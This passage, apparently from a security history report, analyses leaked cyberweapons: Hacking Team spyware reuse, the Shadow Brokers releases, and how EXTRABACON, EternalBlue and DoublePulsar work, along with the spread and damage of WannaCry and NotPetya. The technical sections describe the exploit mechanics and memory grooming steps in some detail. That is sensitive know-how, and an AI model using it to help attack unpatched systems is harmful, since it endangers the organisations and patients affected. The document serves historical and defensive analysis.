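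To wake the implant, an operator had to send a message containing a secret key that matched a value stored in the program. 360 Netlab's researchers replaced that value in their own copy, sent the copy a message, and watched it connect to a server they had set up. They needed neither the attackers' source code nor the original key.

The attackers' targets are unknown. 360 Netlab captured only one sample and named no victims. It thought the CIA was probably not responsible, because the changes to the code were fairly simple and the attackers had used a known vulnerability. This argument is weaker than the code comparison, since capable groups such as APT3 also use public exploits.

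### When the supposed copycat is the owner

Owners sometimes keep using their code after it leaks. In March 2018, ESET (2018) reported finding new RCS samples in 14 countries, compiled between September 2015 and October 2017. At least two arrived as programs disguised as PDF documents, with names probably meant for diplomats. ESET concluded with high confidence that Hacking Team's own developers had made all the samples except one, which was Callisto's, although anyone could have downloaded the source code and built copies.

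The version numbers show the difference. These are some of the Scout samples that ESET compared:

| Compiled | Scout version | Signing certificate issued to |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March 2015, before the leak | 13 | "Open Source Developer, meicun ge" |
| 4 September 2015 | 15 | Valeriano Bedeschi |
| 19 October 2015 | 16 | Raffaele Carnacina |
| 5 January 2016 (Callisto) | 13 | "SPC" |
| 18 January 2016 | 17 | Raffaele Carnacina |

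Callisto's copy still had the number of the last version before the leak, while the new samples continued the numbering. Bedeschi co-founded Hacking Team. The six certificates on the new samples had been issued one after another. The developers had also compiled Scout and Soldier, a fuller RCS implant, soon after each other, often on the same day, as the company did before the leak.

Small changes in the code supported the same conclusion. To get past one antivirus product, Scout added random data to its own file when it installed itself. This brought the file to 4 MB before the leak and 6 MB after it. The developers had also improved the random numbers and changed a fake error message, as Hacking Team had regularly done. Kafka accepts that none of these clues is conclusive alone. A careful copycat could have continued the version numbers, for instance, but would have been much less likely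 to reproduce the whole pattern.

Later findings support ESET's conclusion. A new owner took over Hacking Team in 2019 and renamed it Memento Labs. In 2025 Kaspersky's *Mem3nt0 mori* reported that the company had kept improving the RCS code until 2022, when it replaced RCS with new spyware called Dante. The later RCS samples had quite a few similarities to Dante.

An analyst who relied only on the match with the leaked code would have counted all these attacks as reuse, although Hacking Team's customers were more likely to be behind them. An analyst could also have made the opposite mistake by recognising Scout in Callisto's emails and blaming a government that had bought it. As with the Flash exploits, changes made to the code since the leak are better evidence of who is using it than the leaked code itself.

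### Leaked implants in 2025 and 2026

Recent documented cases of outsiders reusing leaked implants mostly involve tools that criminals wrote. There seems to be no public case from 2025 or 2026 of outsiders rebuilding an implant from a spyware vendor or an intelligence agency, but a rebuilt implant can go unnoticed for years, as xdr33 did.

XWorm, which gives criminals remote control of a victim's computer, spread further after its builder leaked. In October 2026, *How a leaked builder of XWorm turned a remote access trojan* (Paganini, 2026) reported that the security firm Netskope was tracking four versions in use and 46 plugins. New tools let attackers track a victim's location, capture audio and control the browser live.

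The source code of Flying Eagle, spyware for Android phones, was circulating on criminal Telegram channels by July 2026. Attackers disguised the spyware as an app from China's public security authorities and used it to steal payment passwords and record screens. According to SC Media's *Flying Eagle Android RAT source code circulates on Telegram* (2026), researchers found 170 servers with matching control panels or certificates but could not show that these were set up as a result of the code being shared. Some or all of the servers may belong to people who had the spyware before its code began to circulate.

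## The Shadow Brokers' releases and how EternalBlue works

The Shadow Brokers began releasing NSA files in the summer of 2016. In April 2017 they published EternalBlue, an NSA exploit that could take over a Windows computer across a network without any action by the user. Hacking Team's Flash exploits had worked only if someone opened a malicious web page or document.

### Five releases in eight months

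The Shadow Brokers first appeared on 13 August 2016, when their new Twitter account sent news organisations a link to an announcement. They had two encrypted files, supposedly from the Equation Group, Kaspersky's name for a highly skilled hacking group that researchers had connected to the NSA. They gave away the password to one as a sample and put the other up for auction, hoping to raise a million bitcoins. CenturyLink's *Shadow Brokers Hit the Light of Day* points out that one of the sample tools, SECONDDATE, also appears in separately leaked NSA documents, which is strong evidence that the files were genuine.

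| Date | What the group released | Defences at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 13 August 2016 | Exploits and implants for firewalls, dated around 2013 or earlier | Manufacturers had fixed several flaws, but one Cisco flaw was a zero-day |
| 31 October 2016 | A list of servers that the Equation Group had supposedly hacked | The release contained no exploits |
| 12 January 2017 | 61 Windows files, including programs and drivers | Most antivirus products missed most of the files |
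| 8 April 2017 | The password to the auction file, which held tools for Linux, Solaris and other Unix systems | Most exploits were for old software, but at least one Solaris flaw was a zero-day |
| 14 April 2017 | Windows exploits, software for running them, and notes on attacks on financial institutions in the Middle East | Patches existed for most of the Windows flaws |

The October list was about a decade old, and some experts thought the group had published it to attract bidders, according to Fortune (2016). The auction failed, and in April 2017 the group released the password to everyone, as Malwarebytes' *ShadowBrokers fails to collect 1M bitcoins* (2017) reported.

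The last release came out on Good Friday, when many security staff were on holiday. Kulkarni, Patil and colleagues (2018), in *EternalBlue*, count 30 exploits in it, 12 of them for Windows. Microsoft had patched the flaws behind four of the Windows exploits, including EternalBlue, a month earlier, though Cisco Talos noted that early analyses took several of the 12 for zero-days. Microsoft had patched another four between 2008 and 2014. The remaining four worked only on versions of Windows that it no longer supported. For anyone still running those versions, these exploits were in effect zero-days until June 2017, when Microsoft made an exception and patched the flaws. The Norwegian security firm mnemonic (2017) also listed an exploit for IBM's Lotus Domino email software that had no known fix.

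### Who were the Shadow Brokers?

Nobody has publicly identified the group or established how it got the files. In September 2016 US investigators were focusing on the theory that an NSA operative had carelessly left the tools on a remote computer, where Russian hackers found them, according to a Reuters report in Fortune (2016). An operative might well have used the firewall tools from such a computer, but the later releases are harder to explain this way because they included an NSA PowerPoint presentation. US intelligence officials thought the agency would not have stored it on a server that hackers could reach, IBTimes UK reported.

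An insider could have copied both the tools and the presentation. Pictures released with the January 2017 files showed the files on what was probably a USB drive, which fits an insider who took them and then lost control of them. One suspect was Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had taken home huge amounts of classified material. The FBI arrested him in August 2016, and he pleaded guilty in 2019 to keeping national defence information, but prosecutors never charged him with giving anything to the Shadow Brokers. The group kept publishing messages signed with its cryptographic key while he was in custody, so someone else was writing them, though that person could have stolen the files from him.

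In *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?*, the US security technologist Bruce Schneier (2017) considered whether a foreign mole was responsible. He guessed that the NSA's investigators would have caught any such mole before the first release, because no country would expose a source who was still in danger. Russia is suspected partly because, as the blog emptywheel observed, the releases coincided with developments in the hacking of the Democratic National Committee, which US officials blamed on Russia. But anyone who wanted attention, or wanted to look Russian, could have chosen the same dates.

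### The Cisco firewall exploits

The zero-day in the first release was an exploit called EXTRABACON. It attacked Cisco's Adaptive Security Appliance (ASA), a firewall that controls traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. The flaw was in the ASA's handling of SNMP, a protocol that administrators use to monitor network equipment. A malformed request overflowed a buffer, a block of memory reserved for data, and let the attacker run code. That code changed two of the firewall's login checks so that they always succeeded. The attacker could then log in without the password, and afterwards run the exploit again to restore the checks and hide the intrusion.

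To use EXTRABACON, an attacker had to send the request from a network on which the firewall accepted SNMP, and had to know the "community string", which works like a password. But many administrators leave the string at a well-known default, which the exploit could try first.

Cisco (2016) found that every version of the ASA software had the flaw, but the leaked exploit supported only versions up to 8.4(4). On 23 August, ten days after the leak, the Hungarian security firm Silent Signal announced that it had adapted the exploit to version 9.2(4). Cisco began issuing patches the next day.

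Silent Signal's *Bake your own EXTRABACON* (2016) describes the mostly routine work of adapting the NSA's exploit to a newer version of Cisco's ASA firewall. The NSA's developers had kept the code for each firewall version in a separate file, and the files differed mainly in a few memory addresses. Silent Signal's researchers copied one of the files and looked up the matching addresses in the newer version. Setting up a firewall on which they could watch the code run was harder. They had no source code for the firewall and never worked out the root cause of the flaw, but they didn't need to, partly because the ASA lacked the usual protections against buffer overflows. It also arranged its memory identically on every device running the same software, so an address that worked on one would work on all of them. The firm said it would not release its version until Cisco had issued patches for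 all the affected software.

Others soon automated the process. zerosum0x0 (2016), a researcher at the US security firm RiskSense, adapted the exploit to version 9.2(3) with a colleague, cut its main code from more than 200 bytes to 69, and wrote a script to find the addresses for other versions. By 24 September, six weeks after the leak, Metasploit had a module for the original versions and about 20 newer ones.

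CenturyLink's researchers saw traffic to the port that SNMP uses begin to rise on the day of the leak and peak when someone published a demonstration of EXTRABACON. It rose slightly again on 23 August, the day of Silent Signal's announcement. The researchers could not tell how much of this traffic was scanning and how much was attempted break-ins.

The release also led Cisco to discover a flaw beyond those in the leak. One leaked exploit, BENIGNCERTAIN, extracted encryption keys from Cisco's PIX firewalls, which the company had stopped supporting in 2009. While studying it, Cisco's researchers found a vulnerability in the software of the company's current routers that let outsiders read parts of their memory. Cisco disclosed the vulnerability in September. Attackers who studied the same exploit could have found it too.

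### Why a flaw in SMB needs no click

Server Message Block (SMB) is the protocol that Windows computers use to share files and printers over a network. One computer, the client, sends requests, and another, the server, carries them out. An ordinary office PC can also act as a server, and Windows often has SMB switched on by default. The PC then waits for requests and has to read each one before it can accept or reject it. If the code that reads requests has a flaw, anyone who can send a request can exploit it. The user doesn't have to open anything or even be at the computer.

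An attacker using EternalBlue also didn't need a password, because older versions of Windows accepted anonymous SMB connections, called null sessions, as Grossman explains in *EternalBlue* (2017). Microsoft had also put the SMB server in the kernel, so the flaws behind EternalBlue were in the kernel itself. DarkSword's developers, by contrast, needed five exploits to get from a web page to an iPhone's kernel.

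The attacker must be able to reach the computer over a network. Firewalls usually block SMB traffic from the internet, but many organisations had allowed it, and computers on the same office network can often reach one another directly. Malware that carries such an exploit can therefore spread from computer to computer by itself, as the worms WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017.

### How EternalBlue works

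EternalBlue relies on three bugs. The main one concerns extended attributes, which are name-value pairs that describe a file. An SMB client could send a list of them in a format from OS/2, a 1980s operating system, and Windows would convert the list to its own format. Windows first checked whether the records fit within the list's stated length. If a record ran past the end, Windows left it out and reduced the stated length to match.

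Windows stored this length in four bytes but updated only the lower two, which is like correcting 100 to 97 by rewriting only the last two digits and getting 197. In the attack that Kulkarni and colleagues analysed, the list had a stated length of 65,536 bytes, but the records that fitted took up only about 65,370. The number 65,536 is stored as a 1 in the upper two bytes and a 0 in the lower two. Windows wrote the smaller number into the lower two bytes and left the 1 in place, so the length rose to about 130,900.

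Windows had calculated the size of the new buffer correctly, using only the records that fitted. But it then used the inflated length to decide how much to copy, so it also copied a record it should have left out and wrote 177 bytes past the end of the buffer.

The second bug let the attacker send such a long list. The SMB messages that normally carry these lists have a two-byte length field, which cannot hold a number above 65,535, but another kind of message has a four-byte field. When a client split a long request across several messages, Windows determined the request's type from the last one. The attacker therefore began with the kind of message that allowed more data and ended with the kind that normally carries these lists.

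On its own, an overflow of 177 bytes would damage whatever came next in memory and probably crash the computer. The attacker has to make sure that something useful comes next. Programmers call this preparation "grooming", and it takes four steps:

1. The attacker opens a series of connections. Windows reserves a large block of memory for each, which fills up existing gaps.
2. The attacker uses the third bug, which makes Windows reserve a large block in response to a small message. This block is the size that the converted list will need.
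3. The attacker opens more connections, so that the block for one of them probably lands directly after the reserved one.
4. The attacker frees the reserved block and immediately sends the last part of the list. Windows tends to reuse the block it freed most recently, so it puts the converted list there, and the overflow runs into the neighbouring block.

The neighbouring block begins with information that Windows uses to manage a connection, including the address where it puts incoming data and another that leads to the function it runs when the connection closes. The overflow changes both to point to the same area of memory. That area had a fixed address, and in versions before Windows 8 the processor would run code stored there.

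The attacker then sends the same code over all the connections, since any of them might be the altered one. Windows places the code from the altered connection at the chosen address. When the attacker closes the connections, Windows runs that code in the kernel, with full control of the machine. Grossman notes that the exploit usually needs more than one attempt.

Like EXTRABACON, EternalBlue depended on predictable memory addresses, and outsiders extended it too. The leaked files dated from 2013 or earlier and included no ready exploit for Windows 10, but RiskSense's researchers later adapted EternalBlue to work on it.

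### A backdoor without a lock

The code that EternalBlue runs installs a backdoor called DoublePulsar, which the researcher zerosum0x0 reverse-engineered within a week of the leak. The Windows SMB driver has a table of functions for different types of request. One type is reserved but unused, so its function only returns a "not implemented" error. DoublePulsar replaces this function with its own. If a request contains a hidden command, the new function carries it out. It passes every other request to the original function, so file sharing keeps working.

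DoublePulsar exists only in memory, so antivirus software that scans files on the disk won't find it, and restarting the computer removes it. Any malware loaded through it may survive the restart. When a reader asked how to clean an infected server, zerosum0x0 advised saving the data and rebuilding everything else.

The backdoor has three commands, which check whether it is present, run code, and uninstall it. An infected computer responds to the check with the same error as a healthy one, except for a single number. SMB clients label each request with a number, which the server normally repeats in its response. If the check is labeled 65, a healthy computer returns 65, but an infected one returns 81.

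Before sending code to DoublePulsar, the operator scrambles it with a key that anyone can calculate from the computer's response to the first query. By contrast, the people behind xdr33, the malware based on the CIA's Hive, had to send a secret value to activate their implant. DoublePulsar's only real protection was that few people knew its protocol until the April release exposed it.

Researchers could now send the harmless query to addresses across the internet and count the infected computers. Criminals could send the same query, then install their own malware on any computer that gave the altered response, without using EternalBlue. As zerosum0x0 put it, "anyone else can come along and use your backdoor". An investigator who found DoublePulsar on a computer could not assume that whoever installed it had also installed the other malware there. The intruder was not necessarily the NSA or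 someone using the leaked files either, since a Chinese group had already used a version of DoublePulsar in 2016.

### FuzzBunch made the exploits easy to run

FuzzBunch is the NSA's framework for running exploits, similar to Metasploit. A user picks an exploit from a list, enters the target's address and operating system, and starts the attack with a command. FuzzBunch reports whether the exploit worked and can save the target's details for the next attempt. The user can then open DoublePulsar from the same list and choose a program to run on the target.

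The release included a tool for choosing an exploit. Check Point Research's *BROKERS IN THE SHADOWS* (2017) describes SMBTouch, which sends a target ordinary SMB messages, works out its version of Windows and reports which exploits should succeed. Check Point compares this to how criminal exploit kits inspect a visitor's browser. FuzzBunch users could run EternalBlue without the knowledge of Windows memory allocation that the NSA needed to write it.

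The FuzzBunch framework was somewhat awkward to set up, because it needed old versions of the Python programming language and of a Windows add-on for it. But on 16 April, two days after the release, mnemonic saw attackers using the leaked exploits to distribute ransomware. The first exploit kits had taken about as long to adopt Hacking Team's Flash exploit. Programmers later published separate versions of EternalBlue that attackers could adapt without FuzzBunch.

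The release also contained tools and instructions for use after a break-in, including ways to delete single log entries, change the dates on files and hide communications. mnemonic thought these might do the most harm in the long run. Many of the methods were already known, but the release collected them in one place with documentation.

### How many computers had the backdoor?

According to mnemonic, an initial scan on 20 April, six days after the release, found about 15,000 computers with DoublePulsar. The scan used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. By 25 April the reported number was more than 200,000. Check Point reports more than 400,000, in about 150 countries, before WannaCry appeared on 12 May. Check Point's sensors recorded the first large wave of attacks on 21 April, which fits the sharp rise after the first scan.

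The two larger figures may both be right. Attackers had about two and a half weeks between 25 April and WannaCry to infect more computers. The figures may also measure different things, since a single scan finds only the computers that are infected and reachable at that moment. A running total over several weeks can be far higher, because some computers lose the backdoor when their owners restart them, while attackers infect others. Check Point doesn't explain how it arrived at its number, but its statement that more than 400,000 computers "were infected" could describe a running total.

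Scans also count addresses rather than computers. An internet provider may give one computer several addresses over a few weeks, so a running total can include it more than once. But a scan from the internet misses any infected computer behind a firewall, including those that an attacker reached from another machine on the same office network, so the true total could have been higher than either figure.

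Check Point could not say whether one attacker or several had installed the backdoors, and a single person with an automated script could have installed a large share of them.

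## WannaCry and NotPetya

On 12 May 2017, four weeks after the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a worm called WannaCry began encrypting files on computers around the world and demanding a ransom. US investigators traced it to North Korea. On 27 June a second worm, NotPetya, spread from Ukraine to companies in dozens of countries. It also displayed a ransom demand, but it destroyed data that victims could not recover by paying. US prosecutors later charged six Russian military officers over the attack. Both worms used EternalBlue and DoublePulsar to spread, but NotPetya also spread through a hijacked software update and stolen passwords.

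### How WannaCry spread

An FBI affidavit, which the US Department of Justice published with charges against a North Korean programmer, describes how the worm searched for victims. On each infected computer, WannaCry went through these steps:

1. It read the computer's network settings, worked out which addresses belonged to the local network, and tried to connect to each one.
2. It also tried random addresses on the internet. When one answered, it tried the neighbouring addresses, which often belong to the same organisation. A timer gradually moved the search to new ranges.
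3. When it found a computer with the SMB flaw, it used EternalBlue to break in.
4. DoublePulsar then loaded the worm onto the new computer.
5. An installer unpacked the encryption program in memory, where antivirus software was less likely to notice it, and the program encrypted the user's files.
6. A window opened with a demand for payment in Bitcoin and a promise to decrypt the files afterwards.

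The new copy also began its own search, so the number of computers searching kept growing. Kulkarni and colleagues put the total at more than 230,000 infected computers in over 150 countries. According to Check Point Research, many of these computers already had DoublePulsar from earlier attacks.

Researchers at the British defence company BAE Systems concluded that some of WannaCry's exploit code probably came from the security firm RiskSense rather than straight from the leak. RiskSense, where zerosum0x0 worked, had published its own version of EternalBlue on 9 May, three days before the worm appeared, so that security testers could check their clients' computers. This version ran without FuzzBunch, which made it easier to build into a worm.

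### How one domain name stopped it

Each copy of WannaCry first tried to contact a website with a long, meaningless name, and would have shut down if the website had answered. Nobody had registered the name, so the copy went on to spread and encrypt files.

On the evening of 12 May, a security researcher who blogs as MalwareTech registered the website's domain name. Once the website responded, new copies of the worm stopped locking computers. The US security firm Symantec credits this "kill switch" with halting the worm's spread and limiting the damage. The kill switch could not decrypt files that WannaCry had already encrypted.

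It is unclear why the developers included the check. A common guess is that they wanted to detect researchers' test systems, which often answer requests for any domain, even one that doesn't exist. If so, the check worked as intended only while the domain stayed unregistered.

### Damage to the National Health Service

The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, examined WannaCry's effects on health care in England in its *Investigation* (2017). The worm disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and locked staff out of computers at 34 of those 80. The other 46 did not report infections, but many had shut down email and other systems as a precaution, or could not get records and test results from an infected trust. The worm also infected 595 family doctors' practices.

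NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments, but this left out repeat outpatient visits, and it estimated the full number at about 19,494. At least 139 patients lost an urgent appointment for suspected cancer. Five hospitals had to divert ambulances. WannaCry infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1 per cent of the total, and staff disconnected other equipment to protect it. No trust reported harm to patients. The NHS had not calculated the total cost when the auditors reported.

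All the infected organisations had computers without the March patch or with versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported. But the National Audit Office also found that better management of their internet-facing firewalls would have protected organisations whether or not they had patched. The worm came in over the internet and N3, a broadband network that connected every NHS site in England. It did not spread through the NHS email system.

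Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in the two NHS regions that cover the north, the Midlands and the east of England. NHS England thinks this is because the worm reached these regions earlier in the day, before MalwareTech registered the domain.

### Very little ransom

By early August 2017, about 330 victims had paid a total of just over $140,000, or roughly one payment for every 700 infected computers.

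Paying the ransom rarely worked. WannaCry could decrypt files if it received the right key, but it had no automatic way to match a payment to a victim's key. According to reports cited by the US Department of Justice, the few victims who recovered their files had contacted the attackers to prove that they had paid. Nobody could have handled hundreds of thousands of victims this way. The NHS advised its trusts not to pay, and none of them paid.

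### The evidence against North Korea

To attribute WannaCry to North Korea, investigators first argued that the same people wrote it and two little-known earlier versions, one from February 2017 and one from March and April. They then linked the earlier versions to North Korean hackers.

There is strong evidence that the same people wrote all three versions of WannaCry. The versions shared most of their code, and FBI staff found no sign that the source code of the earlier ones had been public. An outsider could have taken the earlier programs apart and imitated them, but this would have been much harder than changing the source code. The three versions also contained similar passwords ("wcry@123", "wcry@2016" and "WNcry@2ol7"). The ransom notes in the second and third versions both listed "Messi" as their author. Someone spent 156 minutes editing the earlier note and only four minutes editing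 the later one, which suggests that the later note was a revised copy.

The best evidence linking WannaCry to earlier attacks is a table of data that helped its first version disguise its messages as ordinary encrypted web traffic. The FBI found the same table in malware from the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and from break-ins at banks in Asia. Symantec found three of the Lazarus group's tools on the network of WannaCry's first known victim, and security firms hold that group responsible for the Sony attack. North Korean internet addresses had also connected in 2016 to a server that WannaCry's second version used.

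Other clues are weaker. Someone using a North Korean IP address visited zerosum0x0's blog on five days between 23 April and 12 May, but anyone interested in EternalBlue had reason to read it. The computer that produced the ransom notes had Korean fonts and was probably set to a Korean time zone, but both are easy to fake.

US prosecutors charged Park Jin Hyok, who had worked in China for Chosun Expo, which the FBI describes as a front company for the North Korean government. The case against him rests largely on links between his own accounts and those the hackers used. Symantec attributed the attacks to Lazarus but would not name a state, and thought they looked more like crime than a government campaign. The two views are compatible if the government's hackers were trying to raise money. North Korea called the early reports of its involvement "a dirty and despicable smear campaign", according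 to Fortune (2017).

### NotPetya arrived in a software update

NotPetya's developers had gained control of the update system for M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax accounting program, so they did not have to search the internet for their first victims. Microsoft (2017) found records of the program's updater launching NotPetya at about 10:30 GMT on 27 June. Updates normally come from a trusted supplier, but installing them promptly made a company no safer from this one.

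Microsoft saw NotPetya on more than 12,500 computers in Ukraine, and then in another 64 countries. Once inside an organisation, it looked for other computers on the local network. If it reached a domain controller, the server that manages accounts and logins on a Windows network, it could also get a list of the organisation's other networks and search those. Unlike WannaCry, it did not try random addresses on the internet.

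One of NotPetya's two sets of methods for spreading to other computers used EternalBlue or EternalRomance, another NSA exploit for SMB from the same leak. These exploits worked only on computers without Microsoft's March patch. After using one to break in, NotPetya installed what appears to be a modified DoublePulsar, according to CrowdStrike's *NotPetya Technical Analysis Part II*.

NotPetya also spread by using stolen passwords, which worked on patched computers too. Windows keeps the login details of current users in memory so that they don't have to retype their passwords for every file server or printer. A program with administrator rights can read these details. NotPetya did this with a tool that resembled Mimikatz, a widely available password stealer. It then used the details to log in to other computers, copied itself across, and started the copy with PsExec or WMIC, two Microsoft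 tools that administrators use to run programs remotely.

No patch can prevent this, because the second computer is working correctly when it accepts an administrator's valid password. Many organisations also gave one account administrator rights on hundreds of machines, so a single login could give access to them all. Each newly infected computer might hold login details for more accounts.

### Why paying could not restore the files

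NotPetya encrypted data twice. It first encrypted documents and other files, and stored the key in a text file in a form only the attackers could read. Ordinary ransomware works this way, and in principle the attackers could have recovered those files.

It also replaced the code that starts the computer. After a restart, the new code displayed a fake message about repairing the disk while it encrypted the file system, the index the computer needs to find files. Then the ransom demand appeared. According to iss4cf0ng (2026), in *[Studying] Analyzing NotPetya*, the malware destroyed its encryption keys, so not even the attackers could reverse the encryption. With the file system encrypted, victims also couldn't open the text file that held the first key.

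WannaCry's developers had written a working decryption program, but NotPetya's developers made recovery impossible, which suggests that they were not after money and that the ransom note was a disguise.

### What NotPetya cost, and who was charged

The Danish shipping company Maersk expected to lose $200 million to $300 million, according to iTnews' *Maersk's NotPetya losses could hit $378 million* (the headline figure is in Australian dollars). The consultancy Deloitte, which helped with the recovery, says the malware destroyed all of Maersk's Windows systems, in ports and offices across more than 120 countries. The company needed until 9 July to recover.

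The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* puts the combined losses of three other victims at nearly $1 billion. They were TNT Express, a delivery company owned by FedEx; a large US drug manufacturer; and Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania. Heritage Valley's two hospitals lost access to patient histories and laboratory records. Critical systems, including those for surgery and cardiology, were down for about a week, and administrative systems were down for almost a month.

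The best-known figure for NotPetya's worldwide damage is $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser to President Trump, confirmed to *Wired* in 2018. The White House does not seem to have published a breakdown. CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* gives the figure as an upper limit, while the security firm NCC Group gives it as a minimum. It is best read as a rough official estimate. Maersk and the three victims in the US case reported losses totaling about $1.3 billion.

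The number of infected computers is uncertain too. Microsoft's data showed only about 20,000, more than 70 per cent of them in Ukraine, according to Softpedia. This is probably far too low. Maersk's chairman said in January 2018 that the company alone had reinstalled 45,000 PCs. Many business computers do not send Microsoft such data, and NotPetya left many infected computers unable to start. Even so, NotPetya probably infected far fewer computers than WannaCry.

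The six men charged in October 2020 were officers in Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Security researchers call the group Sandworm. Prosecutors say four of them, Yuriy Andrienko, Sergey Detistov, Pavel Frolov and Petr Pliskin, developed parts of NotPetya. Prosecutors also accuse the group of earlier attacks on Ukraine's power grid, finance ministry and treasury, which makes NotPetya look like part of a longer campaign. No court has tried the officers, so the charges remain unproven.

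### How much of WannaCry's harm came from the leak?

Symantec found that earlier versions of WannaCry were almost identical to the May version except in how they spread, so comparing them is close to a natural experiment on the effect of the spreading method.

| First seen | How it spread | Known victims |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2017 | Stolen passwords | One organisation |
| 27 March 2017 | Stolen passwords | At least five organisations |
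| 12 May 2017 | EternalBlue | More than 230,000 computers |

Before WannaCry used EternalBlue, it spread within an organisation using stolen passwords, and in February it infected more than 100 computers at one organisation within two minutes. But one organisation's passwords don't normally work at another, so the attackers had to break into each one separately. At one victim in the spring, they spent at least five days on the network before they ran the ransomware. With EternalBlue, the worm could get into the next organisation without the attackers' help.

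Symantec concluded that the leak had turned a limited danger into a global one. The attackers had also changed their method, so the comparison is imperfect. Earlier in the spring they ran each attack by hand, while in May they used a worm that spread automatically. But they could hardly have made that change using passwords alone.

The group behind WannaCry might have built a similar worm without the leak, since skilled developers could use Microsoft's patch of 14 March to find the flaw themselves. On numerous days from 23 March, three weeks before the leak, someone using a North Korean address visited the Microsoft website that described the patch, though the FBI could not tell which pages the person read. Even if the group was already working on the flaw, it seems to have had no exploit ready. Its attacks that spring still used passwords, and its worm probably contained RiskSense's code.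 The WannaCry worm would very probably not have appeared in May 2017 without the leak.

Besides the leaked exploit, the worm needed unpatched computers and networks that accepted SMB connections from outside. The National Audit Office found that NHS trusts with large Windows networks were among the worst affected, because the worm could spread automatically inside them.

### How much of NotPetya's harm came from the leak?

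NotPetya is harder to assess, because its developers used the exploits and the passwords together. The best evidence comes from a replica that NCC Group built, without the destructive part, for a company that had escaped the attack and wanted to know what NotPetya would have done on its network. The replica, called EternalGlue, reported each infection to a central server, stayed within an approved list of addresses and had a kill switch. NCC Group names the commodities trader Trafigura as a client for this work.

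Brough's *EternalGlue revisited* describes the first live test of the EternalGlue worm, on an engineering network that the client had isolated from its other systems. The client started the worm with few privileges on one computer. It found three unpatched computers, took them over, and collected passwords. Within ten minutes it had used the passwords to spread through the whole departmental network, and two minutes later it reached the domain controller. When the client stopped the test after 45 minutes, the worm had infected all 107 computers.

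On the main corporate network, the malware took half an hour to find an unpatched computer, which was in Switzerland. A security setting then slowed it down, but it got into a badly configured network for software developers and infected more than 200 computers there in 15 minutes.

In the first test, the exploits took over only three of the 107 computers, but the worm could not have collected the other passwords without them. NCC Group's researchers Aaron Adams and Cedric Halbronn said their worm "will not get through anything" in a fully patched environment, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Several of their earlier runs had failed, partly because antivirus software blocked the worm.

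The same researchers found that privileges mattered just as much. The worm could not spread by password if it started under a user without administrator rights. If it started under an administrator with access to every computer, it spread to all of them without an exploit. The leaked tools were therefore decisive only where NotPetya started under a user with few privileges and could reach an unpatched computer.

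How often this happened in the real attack is unknown. The M.E.Doc update put NotPetya on thousands of computers at once, and an organisation could lose its whole network if one copy of the worm had administrator rights. Maersk said that Windows and antivirus updates "were not an effective protection in this case". This fits a worm that spread mainly by password, but it doesn't show that every computer at Maersk had the patch, and one unpatched machine could have been enough to start the spread.

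The exploits were also unreliable. Whitehouse (2017) writes in *EternalGlue part one* that, in NCC Group's experience, EternalBlue could fail nine times out of ten in some cases. A worm that relied only on the exploits would have spread more slowly and would not have infected patched computers. It would still have destroyed data on many machines in Ukraine, but it probably would not have wiped whole corporate networks within an hour.

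Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much of the $10 billion in damage each method caused. The hijacked update explains which organisations NotPetya entered, and stolen passwords probably explain most of the spread inside them. In networks with few internal barriers, the worm could spread from one infected office to all the others. The NSA exploits made it more dependable, because it could use them when stolen passwords failed, and passwords when the exploits failed. The Russian officers could do great damage without the exploits. Prosecutors say they had already caused blackouts in Ukraine with other malware before the Shadow Brokers published any Windows exploits. An attack through M.E.Doc without the leaked tools would probably still have ruined the networks of many companies, though it would have spared some.

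### Why both worms went so far beyond their likely targets

WannaCry seems to have had no particular targets after its first infection. It spread by trying random internet addresses, so it was as likely to reach a hospital as a company that would pay. Criminals who pick their victims can choose ones with money and negotiate with them. WannaCry's operators gave up those advantages to reach more victims, but this did them little good because they had no practical way to collect from so many people.

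NotPetya's developers targeted their attack more carefully than WannaCry's. They spread the worm through M.E.Doc, accounting software that companies used to pay taxes in Ukraine, and restricted its search to networks inside the organisations it entered. But foreign companies with business in Ukraine also used M.E.Doc, and their Ukrainian offices shared networks with the rest of the company. Palo Alto Networks reported on the day of the attack that NotPetya was crossing national borders inside the systems of global organisations with offices in Ukraine. Maersk's container line, port terminals and logistics business all exchanged data, and the company had to shut down systems in all three.

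It is uncertain whether the officers wanted this. They may have limited the search to internal networks to keep the damage in Ukraine, or because it was a quick way to find more computers with the same passwords. They may also have wanted to punish foreign companies for doing business there. Their intent hardly mattered after the release, because NotPetya worked without instructions from a server and nobody could call it back.

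## Why patched exploits kept working

Microsoft patched the flaws behind EternalBlue two months before WannaCry appeared, but criminals were still using the exploit to spread malware years later. A patch protects a computer only once someone installs it, and some owners take years to install it or never do.

### How a leaked exploit loses value

After a leak, the software's maker has to learn of the flaw and write a patch, which took Adobe two days for the first of Hacking Team's Flash flaws. Until the patch is released, the exploit works on every computer with an affected version. The number of exposed computers then falls steeply for a few weeks, but after that it barely changes for years. Owners who patch quickly do so early, so the computers still exposed increasingly belong to owners who patch slowly.

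Suppose that a million computers have a flaw on the day the patch comes out. Automatic updates cover 700,000 of them, and each week half of those still exposed receive the patch. Another 250,000 belong to organisations that test updates first and patch half of their remaining computers every three months. Nobody looks after the last 50,000, and only half of these get the patch or go out of use every two years. These figures are invented, but they give a realistic shape:

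| Time since the patch | Automatic updates | Tested first | Neglected | Total exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700,000 | 250,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| One month | 35,000 | 198,000 | 49,000 | 282,000 |
| One year | 0 | 16,000 | 35,000 | 51,000 |
| Five years | 0 | 0 | 9,000 | 9,000 |

In the example, owners fix 72 per cent of the computers in the first month, but 5 per cent are still exposed after a year and just under 1 per cent after five years. If owners kept up the first month's rate, practically none would be exposed after a year.

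A spy who wants to get into one ministry has little use for an exploit that works only on the 1 per cent of computers still unpatched, but a criminal who tries every address on the internet can still make money from 9,000 victims.

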